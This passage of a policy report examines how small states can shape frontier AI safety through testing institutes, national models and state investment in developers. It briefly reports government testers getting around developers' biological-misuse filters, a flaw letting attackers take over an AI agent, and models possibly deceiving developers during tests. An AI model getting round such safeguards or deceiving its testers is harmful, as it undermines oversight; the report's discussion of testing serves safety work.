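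In the hacking strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models and changed one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference, and neither did raising the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million. Repetition mattered more. On the easier of two sets of tasks, the models solved about half the tasks in some attempts but not in others. If a model has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten is

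1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A hacker can keep trying, so a tester learns very little from a single attempt. The uncertainty stopped shrinking after about five attempts, which is useful for an institute with a small budget.

The exercise gave Singapore real influence over method. Adan and colleagues examined who did what in all three joint tests and found that the lead institutes also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Canada and Kenya contributed translations, analysis and, in Kenya's case, new tasks, but neither has a documented role in running a model. Singapore decided how to score its strand, and the others worked from its guide. But it gained no influence over a developer, because the test didn't involve an upcoming release or name any product.

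### The network drops "safety" from its name

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began in San Francisco in November 2024 to start "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which links the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

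The new name is partly more accurate, because the work had already concentrated on methods, but it also narrows the purpose. Members can agree on how to measure a model's hacking ability without agreeing on what a developer should do about the result, which probably helps keep the United States involved. In 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside testers, which covers choosing tests, comparing results and getting a model to show its full ability. Singapore's institute wrote a companion piece on testing whole AI products as well as the models inside them. But Adan and colleagues found no published joint test after July 2025.

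### Norway works through Britain's institute

A small state can also rely on a larger institute. On 12 November 2026 Norway and Britain signed a statement of intent in Oslo that covers AI testing, among other subjects. Britain's institute and AI Norway, the Norwegian government's AI body, plan to share good practice in security and testing, as well as knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The two countries' cyber security agencies will take part. The *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) creates no legal rights or obligations.

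Using another country's findings is much cheaper than running an institute. If Norway employed five specialists at $200,000 each to study British findings and pass on warnings, it would spend $1 million a year, about 1% of the British institute's 2025 budget. Norway could also start immediately and would not have to compete for scarce experts.

In return, Norway gives up control over what it learns. Britain decides which models to test and may have promised developers not to share the results. It is unlikely to prioritize Norwegian-language safeguards or software in Norwegian hydropower plants. If a developer stops giving Britain its models, Norway loses that information too. Singapore's earlier agreement with Britain covers research, international norms, knowledge exchange and testing frameworks, according to GovInsider's *Singapore and UK governments partner on AI safety efforts*. But Singapore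 has its own test results to trade.

Norway could instead offer Britain secure hosting of computing capacity, which the same statement covers. Norway has the cheap electricity that Britain lacks. In exchange, it could ask Britain for a firm promise, for example to share its findings on a new model's hacking abilities within days.

### Certifying what rivals cannot check

*Brokerage in the Black Box* suggests that an institute could gain more influence if the United States and China both relied on its certificates. The paper predicts that AI will stay opaque, because tools meant to explain a model's answers can contradict each other, and companies and governments have commercial and military reasons for secrecy. It compares certification to the approval of medicines, which regulators base on trials without understanding every effect on the body. The United States and China cannot reliably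 verify each other's AI capabilities or promises, so the checking is left to technically skilled states with ties to both.

The paper counts Singapore, South Korea and India among these "technological swing states". Korea's chip factories tie it to particular supply chains for years, whereas Singapore works mainly with standards, data rules and software, and can join one project with Washington and another with Beijing. In October 2026 Singapore took a step towards certification with an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms, described in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

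Unlike a medicines regulator, Singapore's institute cannot demand a company's data or keep its product off the market. Because AI models are opaque, Singapore could confirm that a model passed certain tests but could not promise that it was safe.

The need for a broker is also uneven. Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights, so British and American testers could examine Kimi K3 without Singapore's help. Chinese officials cannot do the same with closed American models, so a trusted third party would be useful there, but Singapore has no early access to those models either. The paper shows that Singapore has respected frameworks and good connections, but gives no example of both powers relying on a Singaporean certificate. It describes itself as an initial exploration and does not claim that a central position leads directly to influence.

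Singapore's position could become harder to keep. Issues in Science and Technology's *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* predicts that the country will struggle to stay open to both American and Chinese technology systems as the two powers separate them. If American inspectors begin checking chips in Singapore's data centres, Beijing may also trust Singapore's test results less.

### The Singapore Consensus

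The best evidence that Singapore can act as a go-between is a meeting it hosted in April 2025. More than 100 researchers, including some from American developers and Chinese universities, produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after deployment. The Singapore Consensus argues that competitors can share some safety research without giving away an advantage, as rival aircraft makers share information about accidents.

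Getting these people to agree on a text was an achievement while their governments were restricting each other's technology. But they agreed only on research topics and made no commitments about any model. The brokerage argument requires others to trust Singapore's measurements, and this agreement did not require that trust.

The changes since then have been modest. The forum is now held every year, and in September 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, cited it as part of the country's contribution to AI safety (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). The same month another minister, Tan Kiat How, told a forum on China that countries could find common ground on safeguards, evaluation and incident reporting (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). China is still outside the institutes' network, and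 no developer is known to have changed a model because of the Consensus.

Without anyone's permission, Singapore could try the next step by inviting American and Chinese researchers to agree on one test, running it on a released model from each country and giving both sides the full records. This would cost perhaps a few hundred thousand dollars, which Singapore would lose if either side rejected the results. If both accepted them, the brokerage argument would have its first real support.

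### Where testing fails

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded of its kind, but it still depends on developers' goodwill. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without submitting it to the institute, the first time the company had bypassed it. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that Anthropic declined again later that month, and that reports suggested OpenAI might withhold new models too. Three days after that article, the institute published its early test of GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI had not ended access altogether.

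Singapore would have a weaker threat. A developer that turns away Singapore's testers loses a free expert opinion and can get another from London or a private firm within weeks, so both *v* and *T* are small in the first condition for leverage. The institute's best chance is to find problems that others miss, which would give developers a reason to want its help.

Tests also go out of date quickly. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network the British institute had built for hacking tests. Once a model completes a test, the test can't show how much better the next model is. If Britain's specialists can't keep their tests ahead of the models, an institute with a tenth of their budget should not try to cover every danger.

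Developers can use a good test result as advertising. Anthropic announced its Singapore memorandum at the opening of its local office, when it was hiring for sales and marketing there. Koh also notes that GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, is one of the company's major investors. Outsiders will wonder whether the institute would hide a bad result, though these ties don't mean that it would. The institute could reduce the problem by publishing every test it starts, stating which version of a model it examined, and barring developers from using its name in marketing.

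An institute's findings are not binding. Neither Singapore nor Britain has a law that blocks the release of a model because it failed a public institute's test. A buyer can give the findings some force by requiring test results in its purchase contracts, but this affects only sales to that buyer.

### Findings that changed a product

Developers have nevertheless acted on some findings, and the known cases involve the British and American institutes. In September 2025 OpenAI said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent's and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse. Some of the reports led to engineering fixes. The American institute found a flaw that would let an attacker take control of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day. Anthropic said the same month that it had strengthened its filters after testers from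 both institutes got around them.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and had an interest in showing that voluntary testing works. The institutes had more access than usual and reported specific faults that engineers could fix. The companies changed safeguards, and neither said it had cancelled a model or delayed one for long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after the British tests, perhaps relying on the filters that the testers had switched off.

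Singapore's institute is not known to have altered a release. Its most realistic way to achieve something similar is to find a safeguard that works in English but fails in Malay, Tamil or another language its staff know well. It can test for this through the public interface on the day a model comes out, and the developer may be able to fix the fault within days.

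## Building a national AI model

A testing institute depends on models built by others, but a government can also pay for its own model, as Singapore, Switzerland, the Netherlands and the UAE have done. The term "national model" covers three different projects. Researchers can adapt an open-weight model with a few tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They can train a mid-sized model from scratch, usually for tens of millions of dollars. Or they can try to match OpenAI and Anthropic, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and which no small state has attempted.

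### Adapting an open model

The team starts with weights that a company has already published. It trains the model further on local text, trains it to follow instructions in local languages, and asks native speakers to help test the result. AI Singapore, a national research programme, makes its SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) models this way.

*SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the September version, which comes in two sizes and builds on models from Nvidia. For the larger one, with 120 billion parameters, AI Singapore ran 32 of Nvidia's H200 chips for about 187 hours. It then used about 112 chips for a day of fine-tuning, in which a much larger Nvidia model scored the answers. The total was roughly

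32 × 187 + 112 × 24 ≈ 8,700 chip-hours

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that costs about $26,000, not counting failed experiments, which can add a lot. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that an Indian project used about 53,000 chip-hours for its released model, excluding tests, discarded runs and retries.

Staff cost far more than chips. *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore's information page for a version of its SEA-LION model released in May, lists 41 team members. If each worked on it full time and cost S$300,000 a year, the team would cost about S$12 million (US$9.6 million) a year. Singapore has set aside S$70 million (about US$55 million) for SEA-LION and a second national model, MERaLiON. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (2025), Tan, a Singaporean minister, said that SEA-LION is "not a frontier model" and that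 the programme's purpose is to encourage innovation, build research ability and develop talent.

The adaptation raised the larger model's score on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in seven South-east Asian languages, from 49.3 for Nvidia's original to 63.4 in September. Its Tamil score rose from 21.8 to 56.4 and its Burmese score from 5 to 31. AI Singapore develops both the model and the test, and its report compares the model only with Nvidia's, so the scores don't show how far SEA-LION is from the frontier. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported last November that an earlier version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters.

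An adapted model keeps some of the original's weaknesses. Nvidia's software for splitting text into tokens breaks Tamil, Khmer and Lao into about five times as many pieces as SEA-LION's older software did. The model can therefore take in less text at once in those languages and learns less from each page. AI Singapore kept Nvidia's software because replacing it would have meant changing other parts of the model.

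AI Singapore also depends on foreign companies to keep publishing good models. It trained the first SEA-LION models from scratch in 2023, but they had only 3 and 7 billion parameters. Since then it has built on models from Meta, Google, Alibaba and Nvidia. Other well-known models for the region, such as Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3, also build on other developers' weights, according to *OpenSeal* (2026).

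### Training a mid-sized model from the start

A team that trains its own model has to collect text and secure the right to use it, filter out private or harmful material, and design the model. It then trains the model for weeks or months and teaches it to follow instructions. A common estimate of the computation in the main training run is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. For the Dutch model GPT-NL, this gives 6 × 26 billion × 1.8 trillion, or about 2.8 × 10²³ operations. The table applies the formula to the main national models.

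| Model | Parameters | Tokens of training text | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8 (2026), adapted | 120 billion, of which 12 billion in use at once | 33.5 billion added | 2.4 × 10²¹ added |
| GPT-NL (2026) | 26 billion | 1.8 trillion | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| K2-V2 (2025) | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus (2025) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

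Even Apertus used only about a sixteenth of California's computation threshold. All four models trained from scratch also used fewer than the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

The research organisation TNO, the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, an IT cooperative for Dutch universities, began the **GPT-NL** project in late 2023 with €13.5 million (about $16 million) of public money. Slides from GPT-NL (2026) show that training ran on 88 of Nvidia's H100 chips from 16 June to 15 December 2025. That is at most 384,000 chip-hours, or about $1.2 million at $3 an hour. Most of the budget therefore went on other things, mainly a team of about 25 people and collecting text.

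GPT-NL is meant to reduce Dutch dependence on foreign suppliers and to show that a useful model can comply with privacy and copyright law. The team trained it from scratch so that they could trace and justify every piece of data, according to IO+'s *GPT-NL opens up*. The team has a paid licence from the association of Dutch news publishers. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026) reports that GPT-NL summarises text better than older models such as GPT-3, which dates from 2020. The team never aimed for much more than that. GPT-NL can handle about 3,000 words at a time, too few for a long government report.

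Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. They wanted to give researchers and companies a fully open model that respects Swiss and European law, and to show other countries how to build one. Training the larger version took about 6 million chip-hours on the Alps supercomputer. Renting that capacity at $3 per chip-hour would cost $18 million, so computing is a main expense for a model of this size. At release, its developers reported that it nearly matched the best fully open models on multilingual tests. Those results are more than a year old, and frontier models have improved greatly since.

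The UAE has two families of models, Falcon and K2. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre of the Abu Dhabi government, makes Falcon to widen access to advanced AI and establish the UAE as a country that develops it. Training Falcon 180B took about 7 million GPU-hours on older Nvidia chips, and the model led a popular ranking of open models when it came out in 2023. The institute has since turned to smaller models that are cheaper to run. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence makes K2 and publishes its weights, data and training records so that others can study and reproduce the work. The university reported in December 2025 that K2-V2 beat one of Alibaba's 2024 models of similar size and came close to a larger one from 2025. The computing for K2-V2 would have cost about $14 million if its training was as efficient as Apertus's.

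### The cost of competing at the frontier

In a securities filing of 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 16,000 times Singapore's budget for its two national models. Anthropic's commitments cover years of computing for every purpose, including research, training many models and serving millions of customers. A national project that served only its own government would need much less.

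Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster, according to *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026). GPT-NL's entire budget would cover about nine hours of that rent.

Leicht also estimates that a group of allied democracies would have to spend about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model. Leicht presents the individual items in this total as informed guesses.

| Item | Leicht's estimate |
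|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and secure data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Payments to keep public support, such as electricity subsidies | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying parts of existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing capacity until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |

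The chips would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power. The final training run would be only a small part of their work, because researchers need many more chips for experiments and for the coding agents that help them. Leicht expects that the project could release a frontier model about two years after its launch if all went well.

No single country could pay for this. The EU, Canada and Australia would form the core of Leicht's coalition, with Norway and Switzerland as possible partners. If the core members split the cost in proportion to the size of their economies, the Dutch share would be about 5%, or $25 billion. That is roughly 1,600 times what the Netherlands has spent on GPT-NL.

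*Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) also proposes that mid-sized economies work together. By its count, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025. The count probably misses many chips, but Leicht's project would need about 3 million chips of a newer, faster type.

### Why Leicht doubts that it will happen

Leicht thinks that the coalition could afford the project but that its finance ministries would refuse to fund it. They would have to borrow for a speculative venture with no clear customers, and voters might object to paying for a technology that frightens them. Leicht told Reed (2026) that probably no treasury in the world would happily buy its share today. Waiting makes the decision harder, because Leicht expects the price to rise by about $100 billion every six months.

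The United States could also stop the project. It could block the sale of chips, or American developers could refuse to let the project use their coding agents. Washington could offer one coalition member a generous deal to leave, or retaliate in trade and security. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold ASML's machines and other essential supplies if the chips stop coming. But the Netherlands would then be using its strongest leverage to protect the project, and could hardly use it to ask for anything else.

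Leicht sees little point in a cheaper version that stays a few months behind the frontier. If the United States keeps its best models to itself, a second-rate model will not make up for the loss. If it continues to sell them, importing them costs much less. In a reply, guywj praises the essay but warns that it could become a case for doing nothing.

A country does not need the most capable AI system for every task, though the argument against second-best models assumes it does. A Dutch ministry, for example, does not need one to simplify letters without sending citizens' details abroad. A modest model could also be worth having for safety if it gives the state something it cannot get from buying access or running a testing institute.

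### Staff who can judge other models

People who have trained a model know how data, fine-tuning and scoring affect its behaviour, which should help them find weaknesses in other models. The best evidence is Singapore's *SEA-HELM* (2025), which compares models from many developers. The benchmark now also tests whether models recognise culturally inappropriate requests. It runs each model eight times and calculates margins of error, which is the kind of care a safety institute needs.

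However, the skills overlap only partly. SEA-HELM mostly measures language, knowledge and reasoning, while the greatest dangers come from abilities such as hacking. AI Singapore warns on the information page for its May model that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that nobody tested how well it resists users who try to trick it. Developers who adopt the model have to add their own safeguards. An institute can also train its staff on existing open-weight models, so a government that mainly wants evaluators should hire them rather than build a model.

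GPT-NL's team has begun comparing its model with the commercial model behind a tool that helps civil servants write clearer letters. The comparison could make the Dutch government a better buyer, but it won't show whether a new model can help someone attack a power grid.

### Open research material

National models have produced useful public material. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) provides 36 billion tokens of Dutch text that anyone may use, including for commercial models. The Apertus and K2 teams go further and publish their models' training data or the means to reconstruct it. Researchers can then trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, which is impossible when a company releases only the weights.

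In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich checked the public training data of K2 Think, which the university behind K2 had adapted from one of Alibaba's models. The university had claimed that K2 Think matched much larger systems in mathematics, but the researchers found that the training data contained some of the test problems, so the score was too high. They could not have made that check on a closed model. They were not evaluating a danger, but hidden overlap of this kind would distort a safety test in the same way.

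AI Singapore has also made a South-east Asian version of the smaller Apertus model. The download list for *SEA-LION v4* showed 296 recent downloads of this version, against about 1,300 for the largest version based on Alibaba's Qwen, so researchers and companies seem to prefer the Chinese base.

It is unclear whether findings from these models apply to frontier models. Some problems, such as safeguards that fail in minority languages, occur in models of every size. A 70-billion-parameter model from 2025 may be too weak to show other problems, such as deceiving its developer during a test. No frontier developer is known to have changed a model because of research on Apertus, K2 or GPT-NL.

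### A fallback if access is cut

After Washington cut off Anthropic's models in June, a national model looked like protection against losing access to foreign ones. Customers can install GPT-NL on their own servers, where no foreign government can switch it off. TNO already uses it for sensitive research, although its staff use Microsoft's Copilot for most other work. Another pilot tests GPT-NL in Gem, a virtual assistant that answers questions from the public for nearly 30 Dutch municipalities.

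The insurance could work for these tasks. It would not help a bank that relies on a frontier model to find flaws in its software, because GPT-NL is far less capable than that work requires. SEA-LION is more capable, but most of its ability comes from the Alibaba or Nvidia model it is built on, which Singapore could have downloaded for free. The national project adds better Tamil, Burmese and Malay, and people who know how to run the model.

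Any fallback also needs hardware. The May version of SEA-LION fits on one H200 chip, so a ministry can keep a copy running cheaply. Serving a whole country would take many more chips, and Singapore now needs American permission to import them. A government should therefore decide which services must survive a cut-off, store suitable model weights and practise switching to them, all of which it can do without a model of its own.

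A national model can improve safety indirectly by serving as a fallback. A state that can keep its hospitals and offices running without a developer's model has less to fear from retaliation, so it can press that developer harder. But if staff switch in a hurry to a model without safeguards, they may create a new danger.

### A seat in negotiations

According to Computer Weekly, Lokke Moerel, a law professor who has advised GPT-NL, argues in the project's February 2026 progress report that a country has "no negotiating position" if it only writes rules for other people's technology. The project helped the Netherlands negotiate with news publishers, who agreed to license their work, but no comparable agreement with a frontier developer has followed.

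Membership of the institutes' international network suggests that a country doesn't need a national model to join, and that having one doesn't guarantee a seat. Kenya is a member without a model comparable to Apertus, while Switzerland and the UAE have such models and are not members. Singapore is a member with a model, but it earned its influence in the network by running joint tests. The UAE's money and alliance with Washington explain its access to American chips better than its Falcon or K2 models do.

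A frontier model could provide leverage because its owner could offer to slow down if others did the same, an offer that a country without such a model cannot make. Leicht's coalition would have that option after spending most of $500 billion, but its members would also have a strong reason not to slow down.

### The objection that a new project speeds up the race

Another frontier developer would increase the competition to release powerful models first, leaving each developer less time for testing. It would also create another set of weights that thieves could steal. Leicht's plan adds to the pressure because it aims to catch up within about two years and depends on hiring researchers who would bring methods from the leading American companies. This objection hardly applies to SEA-LION or GPT-NL, which are too far behind to affect anyone's release date.

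Supporters can reply that a public project would have better incentives. Leicht points out that it would not have to win consumers or please investors early on, and that governments would have direct access to its managers. Those governments could insist on outside testing from the first day. That is an advantage over a private company, but governments compete too, and a coalition that had bet its security on catching up would find it hard to delay a model because of a worrying test result.

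The reply is stronger if the new project replaces others. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier models together, while an international agency checks each country's rules and only countries that pass may import advanced chips. There would be fewer competitors if American companies stopped their own largest training runs, but Washington would have to agree, and China would still be outside the arrangement. Leicht's coalition exists because its members no longer trust Washington, so it would add a competitor.

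A small state invited to join a frontier project should therefore ask whether the project would replace an existing competitor and who could stop a training run. It should put its safety conditions in the founding agreement, before it pays. Leicht wants members to commit most of their money irrevocably, so a member that later disagreed would have little left to withhold.

### Why Singapore gave up competing on scale

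Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said in May 2026 that the country would not try to outspend the world's biggest spenders on AI. "We do not have such ..." she said, according to GovInsider's *In a two-horse AI race, not hitching a ride is the way*. The $500 billion in Leicht's estimate is most of Singapore's annual GDP. The 5 to 6 gigawatts of power would be about 20 times the capacity in Singapore's two data-centre competitions.

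Singapore aims to profit from using AI well. It has prioritized healthcare, finance, advanced manufacturing, and connectivity and logistics, which together produce more than 40% of its output. *Singapore's AI bet shifts from model race to deployment* (Yu, 2026) describes a move from small pilots to wider use in companies, along with more reliable access to computing. Chatham House likewise advises middle powers to invest in people and research while the US and China dominate frontier AI.

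The change is smaller than it sounds, because SEA-LION was never close to the frontier and AI Singapore stopped training it from scratch after the first version. Singapore has also continued the project, and version 4.8 came out four months after Teo's speech. The government could use the project more for safety by lending SEA-LION's linguists to the testing institute, where they could help check new models' safeguards in local languages.

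## Buying shares in AI developers

GIC, one of Singapore's state investors, has put more than eighty times as much money into Anthropic as the government has set aside for its two national AI models. Funds from Abu Dhabi and Qatar have also invested in frontier developers, so several small states own part of the companies whose behaviour they might want to change. The investments have been very profitable, but no fund has announced that it obtained a safety commitment in return.

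### What a shareholder can do

An investor in a private company gets most of its rights from contracts it negotiates before investing. In each funding round, one or more lead investors agree the price and main terms with the company, and the others usually accept them. Larger shareholders typically get regular financial statements and a chance to buy into later rounds under an investors' rights agreement. A lead investor can also ask for a board seat, a veto over certain decisions, or a side letter, which is a separate contract with that investor alone. In a side letter, the company could promise to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

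At Anthropic, investing early bought more formal power than investing large sums. Before the company listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, its voting preferred shareholders, mainly outside investors, together elected one of seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That director came from Spark Capital, which invested $75 million in 2023. *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Spark was the only venture firm known to have a board seat. GIC invested sixty times as much, mostly later, and has not disclosed having one. An earlier version of Anthropic's charter also required either the investors' director or 61% of the board to approve certain decisions listed in a secret agreement, but the company had dropped that rule by October.

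Anyone can buy shares in a listed company, and shares of the same class carry the same rights. Shareholders vote on directors and can propose that the company publish a report or adopt a policy. American rules let someone file a proposal after holding $25,000 of shares for a year, so an investor who first bought Anthropic shares at the listing would have to wait until November 2027. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if they pass. Since November 2025, the US securities regulator has mostly stopped ruling on whether companies may leave proposals off the ballot, which makes it easier for companies to do so.

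A listed company has to publish its accounts and main risks. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that an amended version in November added text on AI safety. A government can read these documents without owning a share. A fund that wants more information may run into insider-trading law. If Anthropic told GIC in confidence that someone had stolen a model's weights, GIC could not trade the shares until the news was public. It would be simpler to have the company send such reports to Singapore's cyber security agency.

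Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Delaware law gives shareholders an unusual right to sue if they think the directors have failed to do this, and in a listed company, holding $2 million of shares is enough to qualify. Any of the funds could afford that, but courts defer to directors who made an informed decision and had no personal interest in it.

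### The known stakes

The table lists the main investments by four state-owned funds. The sums in brackets are for whole funding rounds, because the funds rarely say how much they contributed. Much of the information comes from the investors and companies themselves, including the May 2026 statement in which GIC (2026) named the participants in Anthropic's latest private round. Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026) gives the dates for Abu Dhabi's MGX.

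| Fund | Developer | Known investments | Own sum or stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX (UAE) | Anthropic | Co-led February 2026 round ($30bn); joined May 2026 round ($65bn); bought more at the listing | More than 1%, estimated from its gains |
| MGX (UAE) | OpenAI | Joined October 2024 round ($6.6bn); co-led March 2026 round ($122bn) | Undisclosed |
| MGX (UAE) | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Joined January 2026 round ($20bn) | Undisclosed |
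| GIC (Singapore) | Anthropic | Joined September 2025 round ($13bn); led February 2026 round; co-led May 2026 round | Over $4.5bn, about 1% |
| Temasek (Singapore) | Anthropic | Joined May 2026 round | Undisclosed |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | Joined September 2025 round | Undisclosed |
| Qatar Investment Authority | xAI, now part of SpaceX | Joined January 2026 round | Undisclosed |

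None of the four has disclosed a board seat, a veto or a right to technical information at any of these companies. They may have rights under unpublished contracts.

*From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) puts MGX's unrealised gain at about $20 billion when Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading. At that price, Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion. MGX's stake must be worth more than the gain on it, so MGX owned at least 1.1% of the company.

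### How many votes $10 billion buys

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of shares. The public can buy Class A, which has one vote per share. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, has a single Class T share and uses it to elect a majority of the board. Class N shares have the same economic value as Class A but almost no votes, and belong mainly to business partners such as Amazon and Google. Class E shares, held by employees, carry votes on only a few matters.

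Suppose a small state's fund had invested $10 billion at the listing price of $83 a share, which valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. It would own

$10 billion / $1,500 billion ≈ 0.67%

Its share of the votes would be different. All Class A shares together have 49.9% of the votes, and the holders divide these among themselves. If Class N shares make up a quarter of the company, which is an assumption, the fund's share of the votes is

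49.9% × 0.67% / 0.75 ≈ 0.44%

A fund that bought every Class A share would still have fewer votes than the founders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that, according to the filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

This has two exceptions. If the founders cannot reach a majority on how to vote their Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share also disappears once the founders' holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Public shareholders would then fill the board seats that the trust does not control, but the trust would still choose most of the board.

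The trust is meant to keep the company to its purpose when that conflicts with profit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, doubts that it will do much for safety, seeing it as a body for good corporate governance and noting that the founders and employees can together overrule it. Its current members include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Still, these arrangements stop impatient investors from forcing Anthropic to move faster. A government that wants the company to be careful might achieve more by talking to the trustees than by buying shares, and it would cost almost nothing.

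Outside investors have little formal power at other developers too. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Elon Musk has most of the votes at SpaceX. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Google's two founders together hold just over half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Microsoft is an exception, with one vote per share and no controlling owner.

### Refusing to invest again

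A large investor can also influence a private company by suggesting that further investment depends on how the company behaves. This works only if the company would struggle to replace the money.

In November, Anthropic could have replaced a $10 billion investor the same day, so *T* in the first condition for leverage was close to zero. Lim (2026), in *Anthropic’s listing draws massive interest from S’pore retail investors*, reports that investors ordered six to seven times as many shares as were on offer. At $83 each, the 980 million shares then on sale were worth $81.3 billion, so the orders came to roughly $490 billion to $570 billion. Investors often order more than they want because they expect to get only part of it, but even half of these orders would have been at least three times the number of shares on offer.

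Anthropic (2026) announced at the close of the offering that demand was strong enough for the banks to use their option on another 147 million shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion. Anthropic raised nearly $92 billion before costs from its part of the sale. By Mowshowitz's count, it already had $131 billion available.

This could change. Anthropic's computing commitments are about four times as large as those two sums together, so it may need to raise money again. On the day of its debut, the Nasdaq fell about 2.3% as investors worried about the price of AI shares and the industry's spending, according to *‘IPO and beyond’* (Chong, 2026). If private investors pulled back, a state fund willing to invest $10 billion would be much harder to replace. A government hoping to use this opportunity should choose its safety condition beforehand, because a company short of cash will want an answer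 within days.

Other investors have already attached conditions to their money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. A fund could likewise pay in instalments and release each one after an outside audit of the developer's security. But Google has more bargaining power than a fund because it also supplies Anthropic with chips.

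### Anthropic's debate about Gulf money

Anthropic used to be more selective about investors. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds, CNBC reported. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, a founding partner of MGX, bought about $500 million of the shares, which carried no voting rights.

In July 2025 WIRED published parts of an internal message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich dictators and was not happy about it. But he argued that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

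Amodei also wrote in the message that he expected the prospect of further investment to give Gulf funds some "soft power" and make their later requests harder to refuse. Anthropic would therefore seek as much purely financial investment as it could get without conditions, and hold firm if an investor asked for more than a financial stake. Qatar's fund joined a funding round two months later.

Critics called the decision hypocritical because Amodei had warned about authoritarian governments gaining power from AI. Amodei replied that the main danger was letting such governments host the most powerful data centres, which Anthropic still opposed, and that taking their money was a separate matter.

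The message is evidence both for and against buying shares as a way for a small state to gain influence. Anthropic's chief executive believed that a large investor could gain influence without votes, and was already planning how to resist it. Anthropic was concerned about demands that might make AI more dangerous, so it might treat a request for incident reports differently, though no fund has said that it made such a request.

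### American screening of foreign investors

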